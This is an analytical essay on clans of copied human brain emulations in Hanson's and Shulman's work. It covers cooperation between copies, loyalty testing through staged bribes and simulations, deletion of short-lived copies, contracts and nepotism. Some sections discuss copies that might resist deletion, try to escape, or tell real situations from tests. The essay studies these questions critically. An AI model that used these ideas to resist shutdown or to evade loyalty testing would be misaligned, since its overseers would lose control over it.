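The first lawyer earns more by poaching whatever the second does. She gets 5 instead of 3 if the second respects her clients, and 1 instead of 0 if the second poaches. The same is true for the second, so two selfish strangers both poach and get 1 each. But suppose both lawyers were copied from one person a minute ago and their offices look the same. They have the same memories and doubts, so they will almost certainly reach the same decision. In effect, each is choosing between 3 for both and 1 for both, and on this reasoning she should respect the other's clients.

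The argument depends on how likely the two are to choose alike. Let $p$ be the probability that the second lawyer makes the same choice as the first. Respecting is worth $3p$ to the first lawyer on average, and poaching is worth $p + 5(1-p)$, or $5 - 4p$. Respecting is better only when $p$ is above 5/7, about 71 percent. On Monday at one minute past nine, $p$ may be close to 1. By Friday the second lawyer trusts people less and may expect betrayal. After a year the two may be no better at predicting each other than old colleagues.

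Copies' choices can also stop being correlated without any change in character. If the first lawyer is in debt and the second is not, the same way of thinking can lead one to poach and the other to refrain. The argument applies only when copies are in the same position, which is rare when they do different jobs.

Causal decision theorists reject the argument even for perfect copies. They hold that a person should choose the act that will cause the best results, and that the first lawyer's decision to respect would be evidence that the second is doing the same but would not cause her to do it. Let $q$ be the probability that the second lawyer respects the first lawyer's clients. Respecting is worth $3q$ to the first lawyer and poaching is worth $1 + 4q$, so poaching is better by $1 + q$, whatever the value of $q$.

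Philosophers disagree about Newcomb's problem, a puzzle with the same structure. A chooser can take a closed box alone or take it together with a visible thousand dollars. A very reliable predictor has already put a million dollars in the closed box if it predicted that the chooser would take only that box, and has otherwise left it empty. Causal decision theorists take both, because the choice can't change what is already in the box. In the 2020 PhilPapers survey, 39 percent of those who answered would take both boxes, 31 percent would take only the closed one, and the rest gave other answers.

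The two sides disagree less about what the lawyer should do before she is copied at nine on Monday. A causal decision theorist can agree that she should resolve to respect her copy's clients, because making the resolution then causes both lawyers to start out intending to keep it. But the theorist doubts that a selfish person would keep it on Friday, when breaking it would benefit her.

Correlated choice also explains only a narrow kind of loyalty. It gives a copy a reason to cooperate with another copy that faces the same decision at the same moment, but no reason to rescue one that is in trouble and can do nothing in return.

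### Drifting apart, and trying to

As copies accumulate separate experiences, they identify with each other less and their choices become less correlated. Their shared aims last only until experience changes them. The case for clans therefore depends heavily on how fast the copies' values diverge, which nobody has been able to measure.

In 1994, Hanson guessed that some copy families would be very loyal and others would fight constantly. In the same essay, he argued that copies might differ on purpose. He wrote that identical twins who live together are much more different from each other than twins reared apart, and inferred that a member of a million-copy family would try even harder to be different, including in her values. He gave no source for the claim about twins. The psychologist Nancy Segal, who studies twins, says in Observatory's *The Science of Twins and the Human Fascination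 With Them* that relatives who live together resemble each other in personality because of their shared genes, not their shared home. This means that living together does not make people alike, but it does not show that living together drives them apart.

Copies might equally want to stay alike. In the blog post *Help Me Imagine*, Hanson asked readers to picture a close-knit community of fifty to a few hundred people who live and work together, and to suppose that someone made a hundred exact copies of the whole community five years ago. Members might refuse to hear anything about the other copies. Or they might want to know how many of their counterparts were still married, and what those couples fought about. They might even coordinate their films and dinners, since groups can learn more from each other the more alike they are. Hanson noted that if a few copies of a husband ran off, every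 copy of his wife might start to worry. He didn't say whether members would choose to follow the other copies or ignore them, but asked how the answer would change with the number of copies and the years since the split.

In the 2006 email debate, which a journal published the next year, Hanson and Hughes discussed whether a clan is one very rich person or a vast number of poor ones, because the answer affects who should receive help. Hanson leaned toward the view that copies diverge quickly enough that society should mostly treat them as separate people. Hughes agreed, except that separate selves might never form if many bodies or copies shared one consciousness over a tight network, which he called "the Borgian possibility". In a clan as Hanson describes it, by contrast, each copy runs on its own and learns about the others by talking to them.

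Another of Hanson's examples in the debate seems to assume considerable loyalty. John Smith, an emulation, could avoid a high minimum wage by secretly running 10,000 copies of himself instead of hiring workers, and Hanson presumes that the copies will not complain. Yet if each copy independently had one chance in 10,000 of reporting him in a given year, there would be a 63 percent chance that at least one did. The example is more convincing if the copies keep quiet to protect themselves, since exposure would probably close the business and few of them would find another job at the legal wage. Hanson can then treat copies as separate people and still expect their silence, but it would depend on John continuing to offer them the best deal they could get.

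Identical twins are the nearest thing to evidence. They share genes and usually a childhood, and unlike the traveller in the teletransporter case, they are alive at the same time. In *Cooperation and competition between twins*, Segal and Hershberger (1999) had 59 pairs of identical twins and 37 pairs of fraternal twins, aged 10 to 82, play a prisoner's dilemma. They expected closer relatives to cooperate more, and their results supported a link between twin type and how often and how steadily the players cooperated. Segal (2017) also reports that identical twins are on average socially closer and more emotionally involved with each other than fraternal twins. According to Observatory, this is also true of twins who grew up apart, and Segal attributes it there to the twins' perception that they resemble each other.

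Unlike twins, two copies of the lawyer were once the same person. They share thirty or forty years of memory, and just after the copying each knows the other's secrets, which should make it easier for them to trust each other than it is for twins. But they also have more to fight over, because both can claim the same house and the same husband. The twin studies make it plausible that copies would be unusually close, but not that they would be wholly devoted to each other, since identical twins are not.

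### Testing copies and starting them again

Shulman accepts that copies would ordinarily change their values with experience, citing the Hanson and Hughes debate. He answers that every copy started from one saved snapshot begins with the same motives and loyalties, so an operator can learn about all of them by testing some. The operator might offer one copy of the lawyer a bribe to reveal a client's file, offer a second copy a larger bribe, show a third forged evidence that other copies had cheated her, and record how each responds. If the copies pass, the operator starts the real workers from the same snapshot, and they remember nothing of the tests.

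An employer today can't do this, because a person who has been through one staged bribe will recognise the next. The operator can also run enough tests to rule out rare betrayals. If 3,000 copies in a row refuse a bribe, she can be about 95 percent confident that fewer than one in a thousand would accept it. Someone in John Smith's position, with 10,000 workers who must all keep quiet, would want far more tests. Even 30,000 refusals would show only that the rate is probably below one in 10,000, so the workforce could still include a traitor.

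The staged situations also have to be convincing. If the lawyer knew before the snapshot that operators test copies this way, every copy started from it will know too, and may refuse the bribe because she suspects a test. This is a problem mainly when she can tell a real bribe from a staged one, for example because a real rival offers her something that no tester could know about. If she can't tell, a copy who refuses whenever she might be in a test will also refuse real bribes.

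Shulman's third check, inspecting the software to see where a copy's loyalties lie, is much harder. An engineer who has copied a brain without understanding it can read the state of every synapse and still not know which states indicate disloyalty. Inspection could help if researchers learned to recognise disloyalty by comparing copies who took bribes with copies who refused, but the operator would still need staged bribes to identify the two groups.

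Testing shows what a copy is like when she starts, but her values can drift afterward. Shulman therefore proposes that members of a superorganism agree to be deleted after a limited time and replaced by fresh copies of the tested state. If the lawyer's copies each work for a week, none ever has more than a week of experience since the tested state. Besides the deletions, this loses whatever the copies learned that week and did not write down for their successors.

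This remedy depends on much of the loyalty it is supposed to protect. A copy who minds being deleted has good reason to hide, bargain or run when her week is up. One who doesn't mind already thinks of the next copy as herself or cares more about the shared aim than about her own future. Resetting can therefore preserve loyalty, but it can't create it in someone who wants the flat for herself.

Shulman argues that even a selfish person would want her future copies to care about each other. Suppose A cares only about her own future selves and is about to become B and C. She expects to be both, so she cares about them equally. If B could later give up 2 so that C gains 3, A would want her to, because her future selves would gain 1 in total. A therefore wants B and C to care about each other as much as she cares about them, even though she has no affection for any copy who already exists. Shulman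 expects her to instill this concern through the same methods of training and experiment that operators would use to raise productivity.

The argument explains why A would want her copies to care about one another, but not how she could bring that about. If, as Hanson assumes, engineers can make only limited tweaks to an emulated mind, she would have to rely mostly on persuasion, upbringing and trial and error on copies. Timing also matters, because after the split B has no selfish reason to want to care about the other copies. When B makes copies of her own, she has the same reason as A to want them to care about one another, but no selfish reason to want them to care about C's copies. Unless A's training survives every later round of copying, loyalty would be strongest between the copies who separated most recently.

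## Copies that accept deletion: short-lived workers and superorganisms

Resetting copies every week works only if they accept it. Shulman defines a superorganism by this kind of willingness, as a group of related emulations who are each ready to sacrifice themselves for the group's shared aims. He calls the specific basis for their willingness "not essential".

Shared values alone do not make a superorganism. Copies of a man who puts his own survival first all share his values, but none of them will accept deletion for the sake of the others. A reader who commented on Hanson's reply, *Shulman On Superorgs*, argued that members need to share only one value, putting the group's needs above their own lives, and could disagree about everything else.

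Hanson's short-lived worker, whom he calls a "spur", is a copy who starts at the beginning of a working day and ends or retires by its close. She doesn't need to believe in a cause to accept this. Suppose the contract lawyer needs a lease checked. An operator copies her at nine, and the copy leaves her notes at ten and then ends. The original spends the hour with a client and collects the fee for both jobs. In Hanson's account, the copy thinks of this as an hour she has chosen not to remember, rather than as death. She may have no interest in her clan's ambitions, and might refuse to end for the benefit of a sister who split from her ten years ago. Hanson told Klein that most emulations would be spurs who last only a few hours.

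### Starting every task with a rested copy

People work badly when they are tired, distracted or bored, and do no work while asleep. An emulated brain would have the same limits, and would take up hardware even while it slept. Shulman's first proposal is to save the lawyer's state regularly and find the moment when she was at her best. Whenever a short job comes in, the operator starts a copy from that moment, deletes the copy when it finishes, and gives the hardware to another copy at its peak.

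The gain depends on how far an ordinary day falls short of the peak. Suppose an emulation works 12 hours out of 24, at an average of 70 percent of her peak. She then produces 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35 hours of peak-quality work for each hour she runs. Fresh copies who always work at their peak produce a full hour, about 2.9 times as much. If hardware costs 50 a day, as in the earlier example of emulated lawyers, an hour of peak-quality work costs about 6 from the ordinary emulation and about 2 from a succession of fresh copies.

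Skipping sleep and leisure doubles output by itself, which accounts for most of this gain. Fatigue during working hours may matter less than the example assumes. In his Slate Star Codex review of *The Age of Em*, the psychiatrist Scott Alexander quotes the book's estimate that mental performance falls by about 0.1 percent per minute of work and recovers by 1 percent per minute of rest. At those rates, a worker who rests for six minutes after each hour would average about 88 percent of her peak over the working day. Fresh copies also tire a little during their hour, so they would produce about 2.2 times as much as she does.

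Copies also need time to read instructions and write up results. If that takes ten minutes of each hour, the gain falls from 2.9 to 2.4. These figures fit Hanson's estimate that spurs cut costs by a factor of two or three. Shulman claims more loosely that the method "might multiply emulation productivity severalfold" for jobs that take less than an hour. To get a sixfold gain, an emulation who works 12 hours a day would have to average only a third of her peak. Some mathematicians may work like that, but nobody knows how much of the work done in their best hours is due to the state of the brain and how much to luck with the problem.

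The method can also handle longer jobs. Suppose a merger agreement has thirty clauses, and drafting any of them requires the same ten hours of reading. One lawyer does the reading, the operator saves her state, and thirty copies each draft a clause for an hour. The job takes 40 hours of running time, whereas thirty lawyers who each read the file would need 330. Somebody must still make the clauses consistent, which is harder once the copies that wrote them have been deleted.

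Alexander describes some stranger versions. A surgeon whose patients have no connection to one another needs only one good night's sleep, because the operator can keep restarting her from the following morning. An employer can also have one "trunk" emulation who goes on holiday every day, and copy her a thousand times each morning. The copies work for 24 hours and are then deleted. Each remembers a life of constant holidays, yet 99.9 percent of the employer's emulations are working at any moment.

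Running hour-long copies around the clock on 4 million computers would require deleting 96 million copies a day.

### Keeping the best of a thousand trainees

Shulman regards copying emulations in their peak state as a one-time gain, and he expects more from methods whose gains accumulate. An operator could put thousands or millions of copies of one emulation through different kinds of training, test them all, and use the best performers as templates for the next generation. Deleting the rest would free the hardware for another round.

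In an invented example, a thousand copies of the lawyer take courses, after which their skill varies with a standard deviation of 5 percent. The best copy will typically be about 16 percent better than the average. If the operator then makes a thousand copies of the best one and repeats the process, with the same spread each round, five rounds roughly double the lawyer's output. But tests are imperfect, so the top scorer may have been lucky. If luck varies as much as skill, the gain falls to about 11 percent a round, or 70 percent after five. The spread would also probably shrink as the easy improvements ran out.

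Training costs little per worker. If a thousand trainees each run for a year on hardware that rents for 50 a day, the total is about 18 million. Divided among 3 million working copies of the winning trainee, that is about 6 each, or less than three hours' hardware rent.

Hanson expects much the same practice without any superorganism. In his account, employers want little variation among workers but a lot among trainees, because they can copy only the successes. They might therefore prefer a course that harms most students but makes one in a thousand exceptional over one that helps everyone slightly.

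Shulman's third proposal is to alter the emulation software to mimic the effects of drugs, neurosurgery or genetic changes. He expects most alterations to leave copies impaired or mentally ill, and a few to make them more productive. He considers it essential to be able to delete the failures. Alexander points out that such changes could be much stronger than today's drugs, because they could act on a single small region of the brain, there is no body to suffer side effects, and the experimenter can reload any damaged copy from a saved state.

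### What a workforce of fresh copies does not learn

Hanson considers lost learning the main drawback of spurs. The copy who checked the lease may have noticed a trick that landlords use, but the original lawyer learns about it only if the copy wrote it down. Suppose a lawyer who remembers her work gets 5 percent better each year. If the employer kept making fresh copies from her original snapshot, she would produce as much per hour of running time as those copies after about 22 years. An employer would keep the copies from falling behind by letting one lawyer keep learning and taking new snapshots from her. But she can learn only as fast as one person works, however many spurs she sends out.

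Copies who keep learning become specialists, and Hanson doubts that anyone could combine their skills in one mind. He adds that the copy who is best on average across many tasks may be much worse at each task than the best copy for that task. A superorganism that relied on short-lived copies of one central emulation could therefore suffer from "greatly reduced innovation".

This objection is strong against a superorganism with a single saved state, but Shulman's definition doesn't require one. The group could keep one snapshot of its best shipping lawyer and another of its best divorce lawyer. It would have to test the loyalty of each, since a year of divorce work might change what a lawyer wants. A hundred specialities would need a hundred sets of tests, a modest expense beside the wages of millions of copies. Hanson's spurs have the same difficulty, because nobody can merge their memories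 back into the original either.

### Buying the same gains with contracts

Hanson's main objection to Shulman is that most of these gains don't need devotion. People already coordinate through property rights, contracts and trade, and he thinks the same methods would serve emulations cheaply. He compares emulations to farmers, who have long faced starvation if their land did not yield enough food, and who often lost out to others who used it better. Emulations would also have an advantage, because a copy can agree to the terms of her life before she exists. The lawyer accepts that her copy will start with certain resources and will end when the copy can no longer pay to run.

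A market with such terms would replace tired workers without requiring anyone to make a sacrifice. Suppose fresh copies earn about 2 an hour and bid the rent on hardware up to that amount. A copy working at 70 percent of her peak earns about 1.4, which doesn't cover the rent, and a sleeping copy earns nothing. Once her savings run out, the owner rents the machine to a fresh copy. The same arrangement could finance the training experiments, with each trainee agreeing in advance to end or retire if she isn't chosen.

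Hanson accepts that this would favour people who can live peacefully with such deals. But he thinks the deals need much less selection than a superorganism, whose members must be loyal to the whole and share its values. He also argues that emulations will need enforceable property rights in any case, to stop members of other clans from robbing or enslaving them. Once courts and police exist, applying the same rules among copies of one person takes little extra effort.

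Contracts are a weaker substitute when a copy's work gives it the chance to cheat. Shulman's example is a clan that has paid for an expensive improvement to its members' minds. The clan can recover the money only if it limits the number of improved copies, because unlimited copying would drive down their wages. A member who sold her own state to a pirate would ruin the plan. Patents and copyright could help, but Shulman expects pirates to have stronger incentives than any software pirate has today, because labour is a much larger part of most firms' costs than software is. Members of a superorganism would refrain from selling their states even without legal enforcement.

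A court also has little to threaten a spur with, because she will not exist long enough to pay a fine or serve a sentence. The law could make her clan pay instead, and Hanson does expect clans to be units of liability, but that deters her only if she cares about the clan. A contract with someone who has an hour to live therefore depends on either physical control over what she can do or her concern for those who outlive her. Hanson's alternative probably needs some loyalty, though less than Shulman's superorganism does.

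### The copy who changes her mind

Hanson doesn't expect spurs to resist being ended. Reason's review, *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, says this "seems like a huge potential source of conflict", since each spur is a complete human mind with an identity of her own. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow, on the blog Computational Complexity, also doubts that people would choose a short working life, even with a long retirement to follow, and thinks Hanson expects emulations to be more rational than humans are. A reply below the post, evidently from Hanson, says he is assuming cultural adaptation more than rationality. In his view, cultural pressure can lead people to find ways to accept what is required of them.

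If this pressure fails, the lawyer's copy might decide at ten to ten that she wants to live, even though the lawyer agreed at nine that her copy would end at ten. The copy remembers making the agreement, so she can't claim that a stranger made it for her. But people change their minds about promises, and courts today would not enforce a promise to die.

Under Hanson's terms, a copy made for an hour's work has no right to keep running. He expects emulations usually to have a right to suicide, and the law might also let them veto copies of themselves, but neither right would give a copy any hardware. If nobody pays its rent, the owner turns off the machine. The copy could offer to work, but an employer would get more from a fresh one. Reason's reviewer concedes that would-be rebels would have only the computing time their task requires, and so little chance to work out an escape. At the speed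 Hanson considers typical, a thousand times human speed, the copy's hour passes in 3.6 seconds, too fast for a human supervisor to argue with it or catch it.

In her last ten minutes, she could still spoil the lease or offer the client's secrets to a rival who promises her a machine. Preventing that takes software that controls what she can send out and someone who checks her work. It also helps if she suspects that the rival is part of a test. Hanson expects emulations to let others sometimes place them in simulations they can't tell from reality, and argues that this would make them especially loyal in unusual situations.

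Retirement is a gentler solution, but employers could offer a generous one only to a few objectors. A copy running at full speed costs 50 a day, while one who retires to a thousandth of human speed costs about 0.05. If one copy in a million objected, 96 a day in the example above, an employer could retire them all at little expense. If every copy chose retirement, each computer would produce 24 retirees a day, and after about six weeks the retirees would use as much hardware as the workers. At a millionth of human speed this would take 114 years, but each retiree would experience only about half a minute a year.

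In a superorganism, no copy should object to deletion, because members accept it by definition. If tests of the saved state missed a rare objector, the group would deal with her as Hanson's landlord does, by controlling her hardware. Devotion would matter most in a copy who controls her own hardware or everyone else's.

A copy may also keep her agreement but stop trying, since she will end at ten however well she works. Bryan Caplan and Hanson debated a broader version of this problem on Econlib (2016). Caplan asked why the makers of emulations would not motivate them with pain and the threat of death. Hanson answered that research on motivation finds such threats useful only for routine physical work, and that nothing like them drives the few hundred most productive people alive. Caplan replied that this research studies workers who are free to quit, whereas Stalin's nuclear scientists were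 not and did complex work quickly in fear of their lives.

Caplan also explained why slave owners have often added rewards to their threats. An owner who can't tell what a slave is capable of will set some quotas too high and then punish people who couldn't have met them. With emulations the owner would know, because thousands of copies of the same person would already have done the job. Caplan's argument about information is good, and it applies especially to spurs, who can't leave. But one Soviet programme is thin evidence for a general rule, as he half admits by calling it "just one example".

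The spur's best protection is probably the original she was copied from. If employers torture the lawyer's copies, the original can stop supplying more, provided she finds out, the law lets her refuse, and she still controls her saved state. A thief who steals the saved state doesn't need her consent. Low wages would remove most of the profit from such theft, as Hanson says of slavery in general, but a thief might want a particular lawyer for what she knows.

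### Moral objections to ending copies

Hanson calls the deletion of a "spur", a copy made a few hours ago for a short job, "a rather small loss", much like erasing one of many copies of a program. Reason's reviewer responds, "Really?" Alexander thinks that even if the question is unsettled, some emulations will believe that ending a copy is harmless and volunteer for the short jobs, and everyone else will fall behind. He finds this disturbing because employers who can copy workers could ignore the moral horror of 99 percent of people and use the 1 percent who don't mind. On this account, the existence of willing spurs shows that employers searched for them, not that ending them is morally acceptable.

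James Hughes raised the problem in 2006, in *The Hanson-Hughes Debate on "The Crack of a Future Dawn"* (published in 2007). He cited David Brin's novel *Kiln People*, in which people send out copies of themselves who last for 48 hours. The copies still agonise over whether they are the original or separate people with a right to life, which Hughes called another reason to introduce such copies cautiously. He held that only existing people have rights. On that view, a government could forbid the lawyer to make a spur, but once the spur was running she might have a claim to keep running.

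Hanson thinks it is good to create lives worth living, but his best defence of spurs (short-lived copies) on that ground is indirect. They produce more per hour, and their output could pay for more computers and so for more lives. Using spurs does not itself add hours of life, because one computer gives the same 24 hours of experience in a day whether it runs one lawyer or 24 successive copies of her. Someone who counts only hours will see no gain in the larger number of lives, and will notice that the ordinary lawyer spends half her day asleep or at leisure while the copies only remember doing so. Someone who thinks each ending is a death will count 24 avoidable deaths.

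Shulman would select candidates for a superorganism partly for their values and views of identity, then use experiments to make them more willing to be deleted. If an operator adjusts a thousand copies until one no longer minds deletion, her consent is mainly evidence that the adjustment worked. Shulman doesn't discuss whether that consent would justify the deletion. Software experiments are the hardest to defend, because the copy may spend her short life insane, and the alteration may change the values that led her to agree to it. Alexander worries about something worse than slavery, in which an employer controls the reward centre of a worker's brain and she can't even want to stop.

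Hughes proposed laws against "loyalty drugs/chips", by analogy with the abolition of serfdom. Such laws would forbid much of what Shulman describes, but they would hardly affect a spur who already thinks of her hour as one she won't remember. Hughes also wanted to cap the working week at 50 hours. The cap would not affect copies who live for one hour unless the law counted the hours of a whole clan, and then almost nobody could make copies. His rule that emulations keep at least 30 percent of their computing time for themselves would give a spur 18 minutes of her hour. Even under this rule, fresh copies in the first example above would produce twice as much as an ordinary worker, so employers would go on using them.

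## The copy clan in Hanson's economics: finance, wages, firms and nepotism

A spur who ends after an hour can't build a reputation, borrow money or pay for damage she has done. In *The Age of Em*, her clan usually does these things for her, because it outlasts her. Hanson expects emulations to trust their clans more than people today trust their families or identical twins. He infers that clans will borrow, vote, bargain over wages, answer for damage and buy goods as single units.

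Hanson had already suggested in 1994 that a bank could lend to a copy family as a whole, or refuse anyone whose copy had defaulted on purpose. He also suggested in a footnote that the law could hold all copies responsible for what any one of them did, fine them where possible, and leave them to share the risk through insurance. Suppose a spur of the contract lawyer misreads a lease, costs a client 1 million, and then ends, leaving no money. If 1,000 copies split the bill, each owes 1,000, and all of them will want to check each other's spurs more carefully.

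Clans also pool information. A clan that buys for its members can ask thousands of nearly identical customers how well a product worked. Hanson thinks clans might coach members through voices in their heads, using records of what happened to similar copies. In his Slate Star Codex review, Scott Alexander imagines a "Council of Musks" that advises an Elon Musk who is dating a Taylor Swift on the problems such couples usually have. Such advice would be less useful at work, because each team develops its own culture, which the records of other copies don't cover.

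Clan members have to keep seeing themselves as one group, and Hanson expects clans to work at this. In a passage Bryan Caplan quotes on Econlib, Hanson writes that copies who made a plan together before splitting up to carry it out will probably feel like the same person, while copies who openly disagree will feel like different people. Clans may therefore discourage open disagreement and dwell on shared early memories more than on recent opinions. They would also keep members from competing with one another, and Hanson thinks copies who avoid meeting directly will bond better. The drawback of discouraging disagreement is that if most of a clan's lawyers hold a mistaken belief about shipping law, the few who have learned better are under pressure to keep quiet.

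### Clan, firm and team

The contract lawyer belongs to her clan because its members are all copies of the same person's brain, to a firm because it pays her, and to a team because she works with the same few people every day. Her teammates come from other clans and think differently from her, though Hanson expects them to be similar in age. In *What Will It Be Like To Be an Emulation?* (2014), he describes clans advertising the abilities that all their members share, while each member tries to show that she is a loyal teammate.

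Hanson expects firms to copy whole teams. Suppose the lawyer's team of five has become very good at arranging ship charters. The five have ten working relationships among them, and in each one both people know who checks what and whose worries to take seriously. Replacing one member loses four of the ten. A second office staffed with a copy of the lawyer and four strangers would start with none of these relationships, while one staffed with copies of all five would have all ten and could start work at once. Hanson adds that copying teams would help productive firms displace weaker ones quickly, and Caplan agrees.

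Copying a whole team also benefits its members, because they keep the people they spend most of their time with. A lawyer copied alone would lose everybody she knows. In markets with a great many identical jobs, Hanson expects teammates to start together, socialise mostly with each other, and end or retire together. He expects less of this coordination in trades that need only a few workers. Larger clans would tend to supply mass markets and smaller clans niche ones.

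A firm has reason to worry about workers who are more loyal to their clan than to the firm. Hanson expects clans to reassure firms by buying shares in them and by protecting their own reputations. If the lawyers' clan owns a tenth of the firm, it bears a tenth of any loss a lawyer causes. Reputation is probably the stronger safeguard. If clients learn that one copy padded her hours, and pay for all 1,000 copies drops by 1 a day, the clan loses 1,000 a day, far more than one lawyer could gain by padding. Hanson thinks this trust would let firms keep employees on site and teach them distinctive ways of working, and would let employees focus on being useful rather than on scoring well in evaluations.

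### Who pays for the training

Copying makes an education cheap per worker, but only if the copies pay their shares. Suppose an investor spends 10 million to train the lawyer in a new speciality, and 1,000 copies of her find work in it. If each copy earns 200 a day and her hardware costs 100, the copies together earn 100,000 a day more than they cost to run, so the investor can recover the money in 100 days.

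Then one copy offers to work for 101. If she can also copy herself, she can fill all 1,000 jobs at that wage, and the others must match her or lose their work. The surplus falls to 1,000 a day, so recovering the 10 million takes 10,000 days, or more than 27 years. An investor who foresees this won't pay for the training, so nobody learns the speciality.

A rebel could do better by starting at 150. Her copies in all 1,000 jobs would then bring her 50,000 a day, until one of them did the same at 149. A lawyer without a job is the most likely to start this, because she has no pay to protect and may have no other way to keep her hardware.

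The problem is worst in small trades. If 3 million copies share the same debt of 10 million, each owes about 3.33, and a surcharge of 0.10 a day repays it in about 33 days. An employer would save only a tenth of one percent by hiring a disloyal copy, which is hardly enough to justify a lawsuit.

Hanson argued in 1994 that some families would centralise the decision about how many copies to make, so that no member was free to make more, and that informal arrangements might be enough in others. Control over copying limits the damage from price-cutting because a lawyer who can't copy herself can fill only one job. If she works for 101 and pays the investor nothing, the other 999 still bring in 99,900 a day, and the investor recovers the money about two and a half hours late. So the clan can largely ignore price-cutting if it controls every saved state and every machine that could read out a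 running copy, which is hard when employers own the machines. Controlling copying also gives the clan power only over its own members. If the clan makes so few copies that pay rises to 400, a rival clan has good reason to train a lawyer of its own.

Shulman relies on shared values instead, since a member who wants what the surplus will buy has no reason to sell her saved state. A copy might still defect. The investor needs 100,000 days of work to break even, whether 1,000 copies work for 100 days or 100,000 copies work for one. If each copy has a one-in-a-million chance of defecting on any given day, there is about a 10 percent chance that at least one will defect before the investor breaks even.

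Hanson's later answer is a contract. In a discussion with readers on his blog, Overcoming Bias, he describes a clan that pays for its members' training and marketing and in return takes a fraction of their wages. When a new job opens, a member can make a copy to fill it, provided the copy pays the same fraction. If the fraction is $f$ and hardware costs $h$, the lowest pay a member can live on is

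$$w = \frac{h}{1-f}$$

If hardware rents for 100 a day and the clan takes half her wage, she must earn 200 a day to cover the rent. At 101 she would keep only 50.50, so the contract doesn't need to forbid undercutting as long as somebody collects the clan's share.

### A contract with somebody who is about to be deleted

One reader objected that "no contract magically enforces itself". The reader argued that a copy who must choose between low pay and deletion has nothing to lose by breaking her promise, and that her clan could threaten to torture her but would have to pay for the hardware to do it. The reader also asked which copy is the slavemaster if the clan owns her outright and lets her die to keep lawyers scarce, and what would stop other members from smuggling her out when the data they must guard is a clever mind trying to escape. Finally, the reader thought competition for hardware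 would push pay down to the cost of the hardware, and said the book puts pay at about double that.

Hanson answered that the clan takes a share of its members' wages by contract, and insisted that "it is enforced". He had said earlier in the discussion that a clan's contracts might limit the wages its members can accept. He argued that clans need such contracts to cover the fixed costs of training and marketing, and that clans without them go bankrupt, leaving only those that use them. This explains why surviving clans would have found some way to enforce their contracts, but not how any clan enforces one against a member with an hour to live.

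A clan could instead seek its penalty from the employer. An employer who hires the lawyer at 101 saves 99 a day, but also owns property and expects to be in business next year. A fine of 100,000 would cancel almost three years of savings on one lawyer. Hanson expects emulations to be able to verify whom they are dealing with and to keep reliable records of when each copy was made, so an unlicensed lawyer would be easy to notice in an ordinary office. Software companies already sue businesses that run unlicensed programs. Fines would not reach a hidden workshop or a country whose courts ignored the clan's claim, so the reader's objection stands there.

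Where the contracts hold, the clan still collects 100,000 a day after the investor recovers the 10 million. Hanson had estimated that the best worker might afford roughly an extra hour of leisure a day. A reader asked why a clan would spend its surplus on leisure. Hanson agreed that it could spend it on anything, but argued that clans are a best case for an organisation that its members can control, because the members are so similar. The reader replied that if a clan needed to learn an important new technology, the cheapest plan might be to turn off every member but one, have her learn it, and then make new copies of her. Members who want to stay alive would vote against this, so the reader doubted that the most efficient clans would share control evenly.

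Hanson conceded that it isn't obvious how clans would spend a surplus. In the book, he expects competition to favour people who are good at governing copies of themselves. Clans might commit to following decision markets, in which traders bet on the results of each option. But similarity doesn't settle the reader's case of the 1,000 lawyers, who may all agree that one of them should learn the technology and survive, and may each want to be that one.

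### Why firms and cities would guard against clans

The contracts are meant to keep clans strong enough to pay for training. Hanson also expects everyone else to try to keep clans from becoming too strong, mainly because of nepotism, which he thinks would be a bigger problem for emulations than family nepotism is for people today. Few job applicants today have a close relative on the hiring panel. But if one clan supplies 5 percent of a firm's workers, an applicant from that clan has a 14 percent chance of facing at least one copy of themselves on a randomly chosen panel of three, and a 40 percent chance on a panel of ten. The copy might sincerely think the applicant is the best one available, since the two think alike.

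Nepotism does particular damage to expert advice. A client can see whether a lawyer won the case, but she can't easily judge an opinion on a point of legal theory, so she relies on other experts to say who is competent. If those experts promote their own copies, their endorsements are much less reliable. Hanson therefore expects emulations to rely less on experts whose work is abstract. He also thinks they may make more use of track records, results-based pay and prediction markets, which let outsiders judge experts without asking other experts.

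Clans could also make politics unstable. Hanson thinks shifting coalitions of clans might dominate the government of firms and cities. Suppose three blocs of clans, none with a majority, vote on how a city should divide 90 million. Two of them agree to take 45 million each. The third then offers one of the two 50 million and keeps 40 million for itself, and the bloc left out responds by offering the third 45 million. This can go on indefinitely, because for any division there is another that two of the three would prefer. A clan that votes as a unit could change sides overnight, which today's voters rarely do. Each new coalition would bring more lobbying and another change of policy. Hanson expects emulations to try many ways of curbing this instability.

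### Did industry suppress the family clan?

Hanson's Overcoming Bias post "Cooperate or Specialize" gives a historical reason to expect limits on clans, in response to people who think that clans of perfectly cooperative copies would change economics completely. Farming societies already had groups with strong reasons to cooperate, in extended families who intermarried and worked together for generations. But industry needed people to move to cities, change jobs and deal fairly with strangers, and family clans discouraged all of this. Industrial societies gave up the clans' extra cooperation in exchange for flexibility and specialisation, which Hanson calls "a huge net win". He expects emulations to do the same, with firms and cities that watch for nepotism and avoid relying too heavily on any one clan.

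The evidence in Hanson's Overcoming Bias post *Beware Extended Family* supports part of this. Countries with stronger family ties tend to be poorer and have worse institutions, and people with strong family ties tend to trust strangers less and move less. These people also tend to be happier and healthier, and he concludes that strong families are good for individuals but bad for the world. These are correlations, and poverty or weak courts may also make people depend on their relatives.

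The claim that industry suppressed clans has a timing problem. According to Broadstreet's *From Trust to Kin*, the anthropologist Jack Goody traced Europe's small families to rules promoted by the medieval Church, especially its ban on cousin marriage. *Economic Consequences of Kinship* (2023) also reports the view that such bans were central to the dissolution of European clans. If Goody was right, clans were already weak in parts of Europe centuries before factories, though industry may have weakened them further. An emulation economy would not have this earlier period of decline, because it would begin with a few scanned people and quickly fill with their copies.

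The legal historian Mark Weiner, in an essay for Cato Unbound, credits the state with breaking the power of clans and warns that they return when the state is too weak to do so. On his account, firms that would be better off without strong clans can't suppress them on their own. *The Costs and Benefits of Clan Culture*, which covers communist China in the 1950s, argues that kinship ties help people cooperate, but that the benefits depend on the surrounding institutions. Hanson's prediction would then depend on whether cities of emulations had governments that no clan controlled, and that is doubtful if clans vote as blocs.

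Copy clans also avoid some of the drawbacks of families. In a study Hanson quotes of 124 management changes at family-controlled Canadian companies, share prices fell by 3.2 percent over three days when a relative took over, but did not fall significantly when someone else did. Investors seem to have expected a founder's child to be less able than the founder, whereas a founder's copy starts out exactly as able. Strong family ties also keep people from moving to where the jobs are, but an emulation can send a copy and stay at home.

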